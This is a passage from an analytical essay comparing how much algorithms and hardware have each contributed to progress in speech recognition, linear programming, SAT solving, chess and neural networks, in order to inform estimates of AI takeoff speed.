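By 2022, the best published word error rate was 4.3%, but the test had become a problem. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) points out that some speakers appear in both the training and the test recordings, and that developers had tuned their systems on the test. Some of the errors counted against the systems were also mistakes in the official transcripts. After correcting these and changing the scoring rules, the paper put the record at 2.3%.

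Developers now report results on other tests more often than on Switchboard. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results, reports error rates of 1.5% to 2% for modern systems on the clean portion of LibriSpeech, a set of recordings of people reading books aloud. That is close to the rate of mistakes in the reference transcripts. Read speech is much easier to recognize than conversation, so these figures should not be read as a continuation of the Switchboard results.

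### Moore's extrapolation

Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, noted that extra training audio almost always lowered the error rate. Extrapolating this trend, he estimated that the error rate would reach zero after 600,000 to 10,000,000 hours of audio, which would take a person 68 to 1,140 years to hear without a break.

Moore's estimate was too pessimistic about what a modest amount of audio could do. IBM reached a word error rate of 8.0% on Switchboard with 1,975 hours, about a three-hundredth of Moore's lower figure. Saon and colleagues made a similar mistake in 2015. They predicted that machines would match people within a decade, but that this would most likely take several orders of magnitude more data as well as better networks. Microsoft claimed parity about a year and a half later, and Xiong and colleagues attributed the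 result to network designs, training methods and the combination of several systems.

Moore's estimate was also too optimistic about how far a huge amount of audio would reduce errors. Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 recogniser, was trained on about 680,000 hours, which is within Moore's range. It got about 14% of words wrong on Switchboard and 18% on CallHome, well behind systems trained on a few thousand hours of similar telephone calls. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Whisper, because OpenAI designed it for many languages and kinds of recording and did not train it specifically for these tests. But it does show that the number of hours is a poor measure of training data. A curve drawn in 2003 could describe only the methods of that time and the kind of audio those systems had used. In addition, no amount of audio could bring the error to zero on a test whose official transcripts contain mistakes.

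### Dividing the gain

Saon and colleagues reported the effect of adding each component in turn, so we can divide the fall from 15.2% in 2004 to 8.0% in 2015. The shares below are in log terms, as with effective compute, and don't sum to 100% because of rounding.

| Change | Error rate | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures to a single deep network | 15.2% to 10.3% | 61% |
| Combining different kinds of network | 10.3% to 9.3% | 16% |
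| More text for the language model and a wider search | 9.3% to 8.8% | 9% |
| Better language models | 8.8% to 8.0% | 15% |

The table does not list more audio because the amount hardly changed. The EARS programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded in the early 2000s, had already provided about 2,000 hours of transcribed telephone speech, according to *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2019). Deep networks did better even with much less audio. IBM trained one on only 262 hours, and it had an error rate of 11.9%.

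The amount of training audio still mattered. IBM's similar network, trained on 1,975 hours, reached 10.3%, so 7.5 times as much audio, along with some other changes, removed about 13% of the errors. But the benefit depended on the kind of speech. In another laboratory's results, which Saon and colleagues list, adding a large second collection of calls to the training data raised the error rate on Switchboard from 14.3% to 15.0% but lowered it on CallHome from 26.0% to 23.0%.

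Better methods appear to account for most of the gain, but the first row includes much more than the switch to networks. The 2004 result comes from a different set of recordings. The network also benefited from years of engineering on the old system. A second stage of training, which judged the network on whole sequences of speech rather than on single frames, cut the error from 11.7% to 10.3%, and researchers had developed that kind of training for Gaussian mixtures. IBM also found it helpful to have a strong recogniser of the old type, because it labelled each frame of the training audio with its state, and the network learned from those labels.

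The table also has no separate row for computing power, although most of the changes it lists used more of it. Even the gain from extra text includes 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points from a wider search, which uses more computation every time the recogniser runs.

Rough arithmetic shows how much the networks depended on graphics processors. IBM's basic network had about 31 million adjustable weights. The 1,975 hours of audio used to train it contain about 710 million frames, and training went through them up to 15 times. At about six operations per weight per frame, this comes to 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, excluding the second stage of training. A desktop processor of 2001 performing a billion useful operations a second would have needed more than 60 years. A graphics processor of the early 2010s performing a trillion operations a second would have needed a little over three weeks.

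Training the network on 262 hours of audio would have taken about eight years on the older machine. In principle a laboratory could have split the work among a hundred machines and finished in a month, but training one network across many machines is a difficult engineering problem. Researchers also needed many runs to find out how many layers to use, how to start the training and which designs to combine, and at a month per run this would have been slow. Graphics processors made it practical both to train the final system and to run the experiments that led to it.

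### The two-by-two test

To separate the effect of the method from that of computing power, a laboratory would have to train the Gaussian-mixture system of 2004 and the networks of 2015 twice each, once with the 2004 computing budget and once with the 2015 budget. All four runs would have to use the same audio and the same test. The researchers would also have to choose the best settings for each method at each budget, since a mixture system designed for a small computer would not show what mixtures could do with a large one.

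History shows how the old method performed on old computers and how the new method performed on new ones. The disagreement is about the other two combinations. Fortner claimed that more computing power no longer helped the old method. The EconLog reader could not believe this, thinking that much faster computers must improve even unchanged software. IBM found that mixtures gained nothing beyond 10,000 states, which gives Fortner some support. As for the new method on old computers, neural networks failed to beat hidden Markov models for a long time, but those networks were also worse designed than the later ones.

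Even a completed table might not yield a single share for each source. Suppose the four error rates were these:

| | Old computing power | New computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20% | 16% |
| New method | 20% | 8% |

If we count computing power first, it lowers the error from 20% to 16%, and the new method then lowers it to 8%. The method accounts for 76% of the total reduction on a log scale. If we count the method first, the error stays at 20%, and computing power gets all the credit for the fall to 8%.

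In the earlier example of effective compute, logarithms removed this dependence on order. They could do so because the better algorithms tripled the value of each unit of compute, however many units there were. Here the new method is worth nothing at one level of computing power and halves the errors at another. The difference between those two effects is the *interaction* between method and computing power:

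interaction = ln(16/8) − ln(20/20) = 0.69

The total improvement is ln(20/8) = 0.92, so the interaction makes up 76% of it. Computing power alone accounts for the other 24%, and the method alone for none. Splitting the interaction equally, which is a convention rather than an experimental result, would give the method 38% and computing power 62%.

A method's advantage can also shrink with scale. IBM tested a type of network called maxout, which helped when there was little training audio but, in the team's experience, made almost no difference beyond about 100 hours. After the researchers made a small change to how they trained it, it helped with larger amounts too. For the view that algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, the innovations that matter most are those whose advantage grows with scale.

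The gain is also hard to express as a reduction in computation. If no amount of computing power would bring Gaussian mixtures down to an 8% error rate, then the ratio between the computation that the old and new methods need to reach that level is infinite. At 16% the ratio would be finite, so the measured rate of algorithmic progress would depend on the error rate chosen.

For a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, the useful comparison is between the old and new methods on the old machines. In the illustration, the two perform equally well on those machines, even though the new method gets 76% of the credit when it is counted last. In speech recognition, the new method would probably have done better on the old machines, since the small network was just about within reach of a large laboratory in 2001. How much better would depend on whether researchers could have found the right design with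 the few experiments those machines allowed.

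## The view that algorithms improve about as fast as hardware

It is hard to say how much computation a better method saves in speech recognition, but easier in fields such as linear programming and chess, where the problems are well defined and anyone can time a program or count its wins. People who think algorithms have kept pace with hardware rely mostly on fields like these, and their best-known example is one of the most favourable to algorithms.

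### Grötschel's planning problem

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. The council took its numerical example from Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin.

Grötschel's example was a production-planning problem written as a linear program. The planner chooses quantities, such as how much of each product to make, to get the best total result within limits on labour, materials and other resources. All the relationships are linear, so making twice as much of a product uses twice as much steel. Solving the problem would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003.

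Since 82 years contain about 43 million minutes, the speedup was 43 million-fold. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. In base-10 logarithms:

log 43,000,000 = log 1,000 + log 43,000

7.63 = 3.00 + 4.63

Over the fifteen years, algorithms doubled the speed about 15.4 times and processors about 10 times. Algorithms therefore account for 61% of the doublings and processors for 39%. Algorithms improved about one and a half times as fast as processors, a much smaller lead than it looks from the raw factors of 43,000 and 1,000.

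The raw factors were better suited to publicity, and the *New York Times* picked up the claim in March 2011. *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), a post from the University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE), reports that the *Times* quoted Ed Lazowska, who had co-chaired the council's working group, as saying that improvements in algorithms "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial". The council's report remained influential. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) described a talk in which Dr Lynch cited it as the motivation for new research on algorithmic progress.

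Critics objected that the example was extreme. Grace wrote that it was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, criticized the council for generalizing about all algorithms from linear solvers alone. In an online discussion of the figure, one commenter said it was by far the largest improvement in its source, but conceded that the other problems there had also sped up many thousandfold. Another agreed it was unrepresentative, since sorting has not become 43,000 times faster since the 1960s, but pointed out that every industry uses linear programming.

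Grace summarises broader tests reported by Robert Bixby, a co-developer of the commercial solver Gurobi. For one class of linear programs, algorithms had brought a 3,300-fold speedup by about 2004, while machines had become 1,600 times faster. Algorithms then improved little for several years. Bixby also reported tests of another solver, CPLEX, on 1,852 real problems in mixed integer programming, where some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Speed roughly doubled each year across versions released between 1991 and 2007, apparently all run on the same modern hardware. The testers had started with 2,791 problems and dropped duplicates, a few that were too hard and many that were too easy. Dropping the easy ones may have raised the average speedup, because Grace found in other data that hard problems tend to speed up more.

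Advocates of scientific computing give similar examples. The table also includes three of these: solving large systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero, simulating many bodies that attract one another, and simulating "spin" models of magnetic materials.

| Case | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share in log terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's planning problem, 1988–2003 | 1,000× | 43,000× | 61% |
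| Bixby's linear programs, to about 2004 | 1,600× | 3,300× | 52% |
| Sparse linear systems, 25 years | 10⁴× | 10⁶× | 60% |
| Many-body simulation, 30 years | 10⁷× | 10¹⁰× | 59% |
| Spin models, 1970–1995 | 10³× | 10⁷× | 70% |

Most of these figures come from people who develop algorithms or were seeking support for simulation projects, so they probably show algorithms at their best. Even in these cases, algorithms account for only 52% to 70% of the improvement in log terms, and the typical share is presumably lower.

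### Grace's six domains

Grace tried to get a more balanced picture in her 2013 report, which she wrote as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She collected performance records in six areas. Where the records combined gains from hardware and software, she subtracted an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total progress.

| Domain | Progress | Part due to hardware |
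|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 5–15% a year in competitions | Little, as the machines hardly changed |
| Chess and Go | Chess: 50 rating points a year; Go: one handicap stone a year | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Operations research | Some solvers doubled in speed each year | None, as the tests used fixed hardware |
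| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

The machine learning evidence included the speech recognition results that Fortner had read as a plateau. In factoring, the largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 200, but the processor time used for a record also grew about ten-thousand-fold after 1990. Grace could not tell how many of the extra digits came from the added processor time, and so could not isolate the contribution of algorithms.

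Chess shows how sensitive the subtraction is. Chess players and programs have *Elo ratings*, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64%, and one rated 200 points higher about 76%. The best programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades. Chess programmers on internet forums estimated that doubling a processor's speed added about 60 points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware contributed 30 points a year and software contributed the other 20, or 40% of the gain.

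But Grace also cites an estimate that a program needs about six times the speed to search one level deeper, and that each extra level adds about 200 points, or 77 points per doubling of speed. If speed doubled every eighteen months, hardware contributed about 52 points a year, which leaves nothing for software. Grace thought this implausible and compared programs on equivalent hardware. Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, so software had certainly improved. Her estimate that hardware contributed about half is reasonable, but the data would also fit quite different shares.

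Grace concluded that, overall, gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. In log terms, algorithms therefore contributed between a third and a half of the total. Individual areas varied more widely. She puts the improvement in satisfiability solvers at around 10% less time a year, which is about 30% of the pace of a processor that doubles in speed every two years. The mixed integer solvers, which doubled in speed every year, improved at 200% of that pace. The middle of the range depends mostly on chess, Go and physics. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the estimate with "low confidence" and notes that nobody there has recently examined the subject carefully.

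Grace warned that people write about algorithms that have improved, so a collection of published cases will overstate the average. Her physics data, for example, came from a report that argued for more large-scale simulation. She recommended trusting competitions more than retrospective studies, and problems that researchers picked out early more than problems they chose after seeing the progress. Competitions are also biased, because developers concentrate on what the competition measures and may neglect qualities that are harder to score.

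Grace's data on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) show how much the choice of problems can affect measured progress. A SAT solver tries to make a long logical formula true by assigning true or false to each variable. Grace found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that organisers had used in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The best time fell by an average of 19% a year, somewhat more than the 5–15% in her summary. João Marques-Silva, a developer of these solvers, had collected examples to illustrate the field's rapid progress. The time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold improvement, though it is unclear what hardware he used. Every solver he tried, from 1994 to 2008, failed to solve another problem on the same list.

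For takeoff speed, the smoothness of progress matters as much as its average rate. Grace concluded that improvement tends to be incremental and fairly smooth over a few years. On Grötschel's problem, for example, algorithms roughly doubled in speed every year both before and after 1997. Chess fits less well. Ratings rose steadily for decades, but on the lists Grace examined, nearly all the progress after 2006 came in a single jump in 2008, when a new version of Rybka appeared. Progress on individual SAT problems was even less smooth. Progress may look smooth in aggregate because a solver or chess program contains many methods, and a rating or an average time combines its results on many positions or problems.

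### A survey of textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson of MIT dealt with the selection problem by starting from textbooks. They identified 113 *families* of algorithms in 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family consists of all the algorithms that solve the same problem, even if nobody has improved on the first one. For example, sorting a list by comparing its items is one family, with 18 algorithms.

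Sherry and Thompson compared algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*, rather than by timing programs. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, needs on the order of *n*² steps. Merge sort, which splits the list, sorts the parts and joins them, needs on the order of *n* log *n*. If we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, merge sort is about 100 times faster for a thousand items, 50,000 times faster for a million and 33 million times faster for a billion. The improvement from the same discovery therefore depends on how much data people have.

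Just under half the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because the first algorithm needed exponentially many steps and a later one did not. The table compares the families with processor speeds from 1978 to 2017, measured by a standard benchmark.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
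|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only when the input has more than about a trillion items. So algorithms keep up with hardware for a large minority of textbook problems, and only when the inputs are large.

The survey does not support Grace's picture of smooth progress either. Families improved in large, infrequent steps, averaging only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm. One of the 14% is the construction of an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 one paper reduced this to on the order of *n*³ and another to *n* log *n*, and no exact method has done better since.

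Progress has also slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then, and the proportion fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their mathematical limit, that the remaining improvements were harder to find, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods.

The survey has biases, some of which understate algorithmic progress. It gives every algorithm family equal weight, though a few matter far more in practice. It also counts only worst-case improvements. Every known method for SAT still takes exponential time in the worst case, so the survey misses most of what solver developers have achieved on practical problems. The survey would overstate progress if savings that grow with problem size came with a large fixed overhead. Some methods for multiplying matrices are so complicated that, as far as Sherry and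 Thompson know, nobody has implemented them. They found that such cases were rare among the 65% of families for which they could count the steps in detail.

Sherry and Thompson think their results suggest that algorithms have been especially important in fields with large datasets, such as machine learning. That is plausible, but they studied only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer. Training a neural network gives no such guarantee, and developers care about how well the network performs as well as how quickly it trains.

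### Old programs on new machines, and new programs on old ones

All these comparisons, including Bixby's, judge old algorithms by their performance on modern problems. Grötschel's factor of 43,000 measures how badly the algorithms of 1988 would have handled a problem that people could practically solve in 2003. Nobody in 1988 would have started that calculation, because it would have taken 82 years. A different test would be to take a problem that people did solve in 1988 and measure how much computation a modern program would save.

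Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old solvers and three new ones on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 server. Each solver had up to fifteen minutes for each of 200 problems. Speech recognition has no comparable test of old and new software on old and new hardware. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
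|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old machine did slightly better than old solvers on the new machine, so Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. But the new hardware alone led to 27 more problems being solved and the new solvers alone to 41 more, while the two together led to 138 more. About half of the gain therefore came only from combining them. Algorithms account for 30% of the gain if we count them first and 80% if we count them last. The true interaction may be larger, since the new solvers on the new machine had few problems left to solve.

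Some solvers gained much more from the new machine than others. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and only 76 on the new one, whereas siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, was the best solver on the new machine but the worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

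Chess gives a similar result over a wider range of computing power. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimates how well a modern program, Stockfish 8, would have played on old computers. Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could search, had it play about 10,000 matches against handicapped versions of itself and against older programs, and worked out which processors the limits corresponded to. Stockfish reached a rating of 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, on a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor from 1994. With better software, a desktop computer could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chips designed for chess.

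Hippke estimated that modern software's advantage was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in computing power. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) reports that Stockfish's rating fell only from 3,400 to about 3,000 on a typical desktop processor of 1997. Hippke did not reduce the memory to what an old machine would have had, which somewhat inflates Stockfish's rating. The advantage also shrank on even slower 386-era machines, because no algorithm can do much with so few calculations.

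One commenter used Hippke's measurements to estimate what it would have taken to win the 1995 world computer chess championship. Modern algorithms would have let a team win with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost far more than 1,000-fold. Algorithms therefore contributed at most 36% of the combined saving in log terms. The commenter added that software would look much more important if the target were the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach that level on any machine.

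Hippke ran the opposite experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), after Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested it. He first tried Rebel 6, an old program from a series that had been among the world's strongest. It lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern version of Stockfish, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. He then compared two versions of Stockfish and found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, desktop processors priced under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. That is five doublings from algorithms and three from hardware, so algorithms account for 63% of the combined gain.

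Hippke also measured the shares in rating points. With eight times the computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. That is 50% of the gap between the versions on an independent rating list, but only 30% of the gap in the Stockfish team's own tests, where new versions play old ones and the differences are larger. He concluded that computing power explains 30–50% of the progress and algorithms explain the rest.

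These figures are rough. Extra computing power usually brings diminishing returns in chess, so if three doublings closed half of the smaller gap, the next two should not have been enough to close the other half. Hippke also tested only games lasting about thirty seconds or less. Stockfish 13 evaluates positions with a small neural network that its developers trained in advance, so some of the improvement attributed to the algorithm comes from computing done before the game.

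The two chess results cover different periods, and hardware improved more slowly in the later one. But much of the difference comes from the playing strength chosen as the target. As a program gets more computing power, its rating rises more and more slowly, and an old program levels off sooner than a new one. The old program needs perhaps 50 times as much computation as the new one to reach a modest strength, but it may need millions of times as much to reach a high one, or never get there. People who ask how much computation it would take today to match 1990s performance will therefore credit mostly hardware, while people who ask how far 1990s programs could have gone will credit mostly algorithms.

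For a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, the relevant gains are again those on old machines. A chess team that went back to 1995 with twenty years of better algorithms would have had an advantage worth about 50 times as much computing power. That is a large lead, though far smaller than the 43,000-fold gain in Grötschel's example. The team would also have skipped the hard part, which was discovering the algorithms using 1995 computers.

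### Hanson's puzzle

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson thought that algorithms and hardware typically improved at rates well within a factor of two of each other, and he found this similarity odd. Huge companies make hardware, with enormous factories and tightly coordinated internal research, while algorithms come from many small groups who work on their own problems and copy one another's ideas. Few other technologies improve nearly as fast as either.

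Hanson looked for a common cause of the similar rates of progress in algorithms and hardware. Digital technologies may improve faster because engineers can reason about them formally, but many digital technologies have not improved nearly this fast. Better programming tools could help both chip designers and algorithm researchers, though neither group usually gives them much of the credit. Better algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible, but that was not the explanation he had heard from people in the field.

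Hanson preferred the reverse explanation, that hardware progress drives algorithmic progress. Researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to try them out. As computers get faster, researchers can test more ideas and find more that work. He later added that some better algorithms may already be known but have so much fixed overhead that they are worthwhile only on big machines, so people adopt them gradually as hardware improves.

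Hanson may have had less of a coincidence to explain than he thought. He relied on an early version of Grace's findings and on examples such as Grötschel's. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, rates of improvement differ by orders of magnitude, and nearly half the algorithm families hardly improved. If researchers mostly write about algorithms whose progress compares well with Moore's law, the published rates will cluster near Moore's law even without a common cause.

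The survey does suggest, however, that hardware and algorithmic gains are connected, because faster computers let people work on larger problems, where better algorithms save more. For one search problem that Sherry and Thompson examined, the improvement is 15-fold with a hundred items and about 4 million-fold with a hundred million. Better hardware can therefore increase the measured gain from a decades-old algorithm. The SAT and chess experiments fit this pattern, since new programs had a smaller advantage on slow machines.

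It is harder to tell whether hardware also limits the *discovery* of algorithms. Based on his preferred explanation, Hanson predicted that parallel algorithms would keep improving at the old rate while strictly sequential ones slowed down, because processors had almost stopped getting faster at doing one thing after another but were still getting better at doing many things at once. Parallel algorithms should then slow down when parallel hardware eventually does. The stall in Bixby's linear programs after about 2004 would be consistent with this, but one class of problems is weak evidence, and linear programming algorithms may just have been running out of possible improvements. Stockfish is a partial counterexample, because its software improved faster than the processors it ran on between 2013 and 2021.

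Hanson saw that his explanation would make huge gains from self-improving algorithms less likely. Grace had suggested that if algorithms reliably double in quality every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She added that algorithms might improve faster than they have in the past, because AI systems could do research more productively than people and attract more investment. If Hanson was right, they might instead improve more slowly, since researchers achieved the historical rates with the help of computers that kept improving.

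## Measuring algorithmic progress in neural networks

Hippke could compare two chess programs by running both. Neural networks are harder to compare because most of the cost is in training, and few people can afford to train both an old design and a new one at the size of today's language models. There is also no formula for the number of training steps a network needs to reach a given accuracy, as there is for the number of steps merge sort needs to sort a list. So researchers mostly compare existing models, using each one's performance, training compute and release date.

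Researchers can turn these facts into a rate of progress in two ways. They can fix a level of performance and track how the least compute used to reach it changes over time, or they can fit an equation in which performance depends on both compute and the date. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls these approaches "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics".

### Fixing a level of performance

Hernandez and Brown got their 44-fold figure by fixing the level at AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network reached that level once the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They calculated the compute it needed as

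compute = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes

where a pass is one run through the whole training set. The best network of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations in each, which gives the factor of 44. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet but 11 times fewer passes, for a gain of 4.3. Over the whole period, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, which is a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

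The result depends on small choices. AlexNet trained for 90 passes, but it was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped training there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the way the newer networks reduced their learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. When the rate fell smoothly instead of in sudden drops, the networks often reached AlexNet's accuracy with two to four times less compute, though their final accuracy hardly changed.

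At the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, the compute needed halved every 17 months, almost the same pace. Other tasks showed much faster gains. The Transformer matched GNMT, Google's translation system from a year earlier, with a ninth of the compute. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota and matched the original two months later with a fifth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown warned that the figures for games came from single research groups over short periods, so we should not expect a whole field to sustain such rates.

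Hernandez and Brown thought the 44-fold figure was probably an underestimate, because their method counts only efficiency gains made after someone first reached the chosen performance level and leaves out the advances that made that level reachable. For example, the game-playing networks of 2013 might have needed 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo to match it at Go. Nobody ran that experiment, so the saving does not appear in any measured trend.

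The choice of accuracy level can matter even more than these details. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated the halving time at several levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only a network's single best guess.

| Accuracy | Compute needed halves every | Equivalent fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
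| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The choice of target strength had a similar effect in chess. Also, if only the latest networks have reached the target, the trend has to be estimated from few networks over a short period.

### Fitting a scaling law

To avoid choosing a level, researchers can fit one equation to models of every size and date. They start from a *scaling law*, a formula for how a network's errors shrink as the network gets larger and trains on more data. For language models, Ho and colleagues used the law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

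*L* = *L*₀ + *a* / *N*ᵅ + *b* / *D*ᵝ

They then added time by replacing *N* and *D* with effective values that grow every year:

*N*ₑ = *N* × exp[*g*(*Y* − *Y*₀)]

*D*ₑ = *D* × exp[*h*(*Y* − *Y*₀)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower is better.
- *L*₀ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
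- *N* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data.
- *a*, *b*, *α* and *β* are constants that the researchers estimate. *α* and *β* determine how quickly the loss falls as *N* and *D* grow.
- *Y* is the model's publication date in years, and *Y*₀ is a reference year.
- *g* and *h* are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective size of the model and of its data.

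If *g* is 0.1, for example, a model published a year later performs as if it were about 10% larger. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so better methods multiply effective compute by exp(*g* + *h*) each year. The compute needed for a fixed loss therefore halves every ln 2 / (*g* + *h*) years.

In Ho and colleagues' best fit, *g* is about 0.06 and *h* about 0.90. The halving time is then 0.693 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Their headline figure is 8.4 months, the median after they refitted the equation to many resampled versions of the data. *g* and *h* are each very uncertain, because raising one and lowering the other barely worsens the fit, but their sum is less uncertain. Ho and colleagues usually left out *L*₀, which they could not estimate precisely from their data, and found that this made little difference to the halving time.

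### Image recognition and Shapley shares

Erdil and Besiroglu had used a similar approach on more than a hundred ImageNet networks. Their equation predicts accuracy as the product of a term for effective compute and a term for effective data, both of which grow with time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

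Erdil and Besiroglu offered two reasons why their halving time was shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. The first was that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy level to reach. But in their own data the halving time near that level was already under eight months, so this does not explain the difference. The second was that Hernandez and Brown had retrained old designs using newer software libraries. But faster libraries shorten training time, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. A better explanation may be that Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet had better-chosen starting weights than the original, which would have made the old network look more efficient than it was.

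Erdil and Besiroglu also compared pairs of networks and calculated how much of the improvement from one to the other came from algorithms, compute and data. As in the speech recognition and SAT examples, each source's contribution depends on the order in which we count them. They therefore used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that averages a source's contribution over every possible order.

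Suppose accuracy is 60% with old methods and old compute, 75% with only the methods updated, 70% with only the compute updated, and 90% with both. Better methods add 15 points if we count them first and 20 if we count them last, for an average of 17.5. More compute adds 10 points if we count it first and 15 if we count it last, for an average of 12.5. The total improvement is 30 points, so the Shapley shares are 58% for methods and 42% for compute. With two sources, this is the same as splitting the interaction equally. With three, there are six orders to average over.

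The table gives some of their results. ResNeXt-101 is a successor to ResNet-50, and BiT-L and ViT-e are later networks trained on far more images.

| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all the pairs, algorithms accounted for 25% to 70% of the improvement, with a larger share in the early years. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms had mattered about as much as compute. But the shares depend on the accuracies of combinations that nobody trained, such as AlexNet's design with ViT-e's compute. Those accuracies come from the fitted equation, so any error in it affects the shares.

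### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to 231 language models. They measured performance by how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, a collection long used as a test. The 95% confidence interval around the 8.4-month halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the compute needed for a given performance fell about 2.7-fold a year, and plausibly between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold. Ho and colleagues also compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The ten best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, but with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

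Another check on the result measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, also from 2019, halved every 14.9 months. The average of about eight months looks reasonable beside these rates, but they differ by a factor of 2.5 even though the models are from the same year.

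Compute and data have larger Shapley shares of the improvement in language models than in image models. Ho and colleagues attribute 5% to 40% of the improvement in language models to algorithms and 60% to 95% to the scaling of models and datasets. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7% of the improvement from an early Transformer in 2018 to GPT-3.

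Rapid growth in compute is a more likely reason for this falling share than a shortage of new ideas. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of algorithmic progress had changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020, and found that it was, if anything, slightly faster afterwards. A source's Shapley share also depends on how much the other sources grew, so it is a poor guide to how fast that source improved.

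Ho and colleagues also estimated the effect of the Transformer, using an equation that lowered the predicted loss of Transformers by a fixed percentage. The estimated gain was equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 46. In log terms, that is about a fifth of the algorithmic gains over nine years. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 61 is outside that interval, but they compared the Transformer with one particular older system on a different task, translation.

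### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

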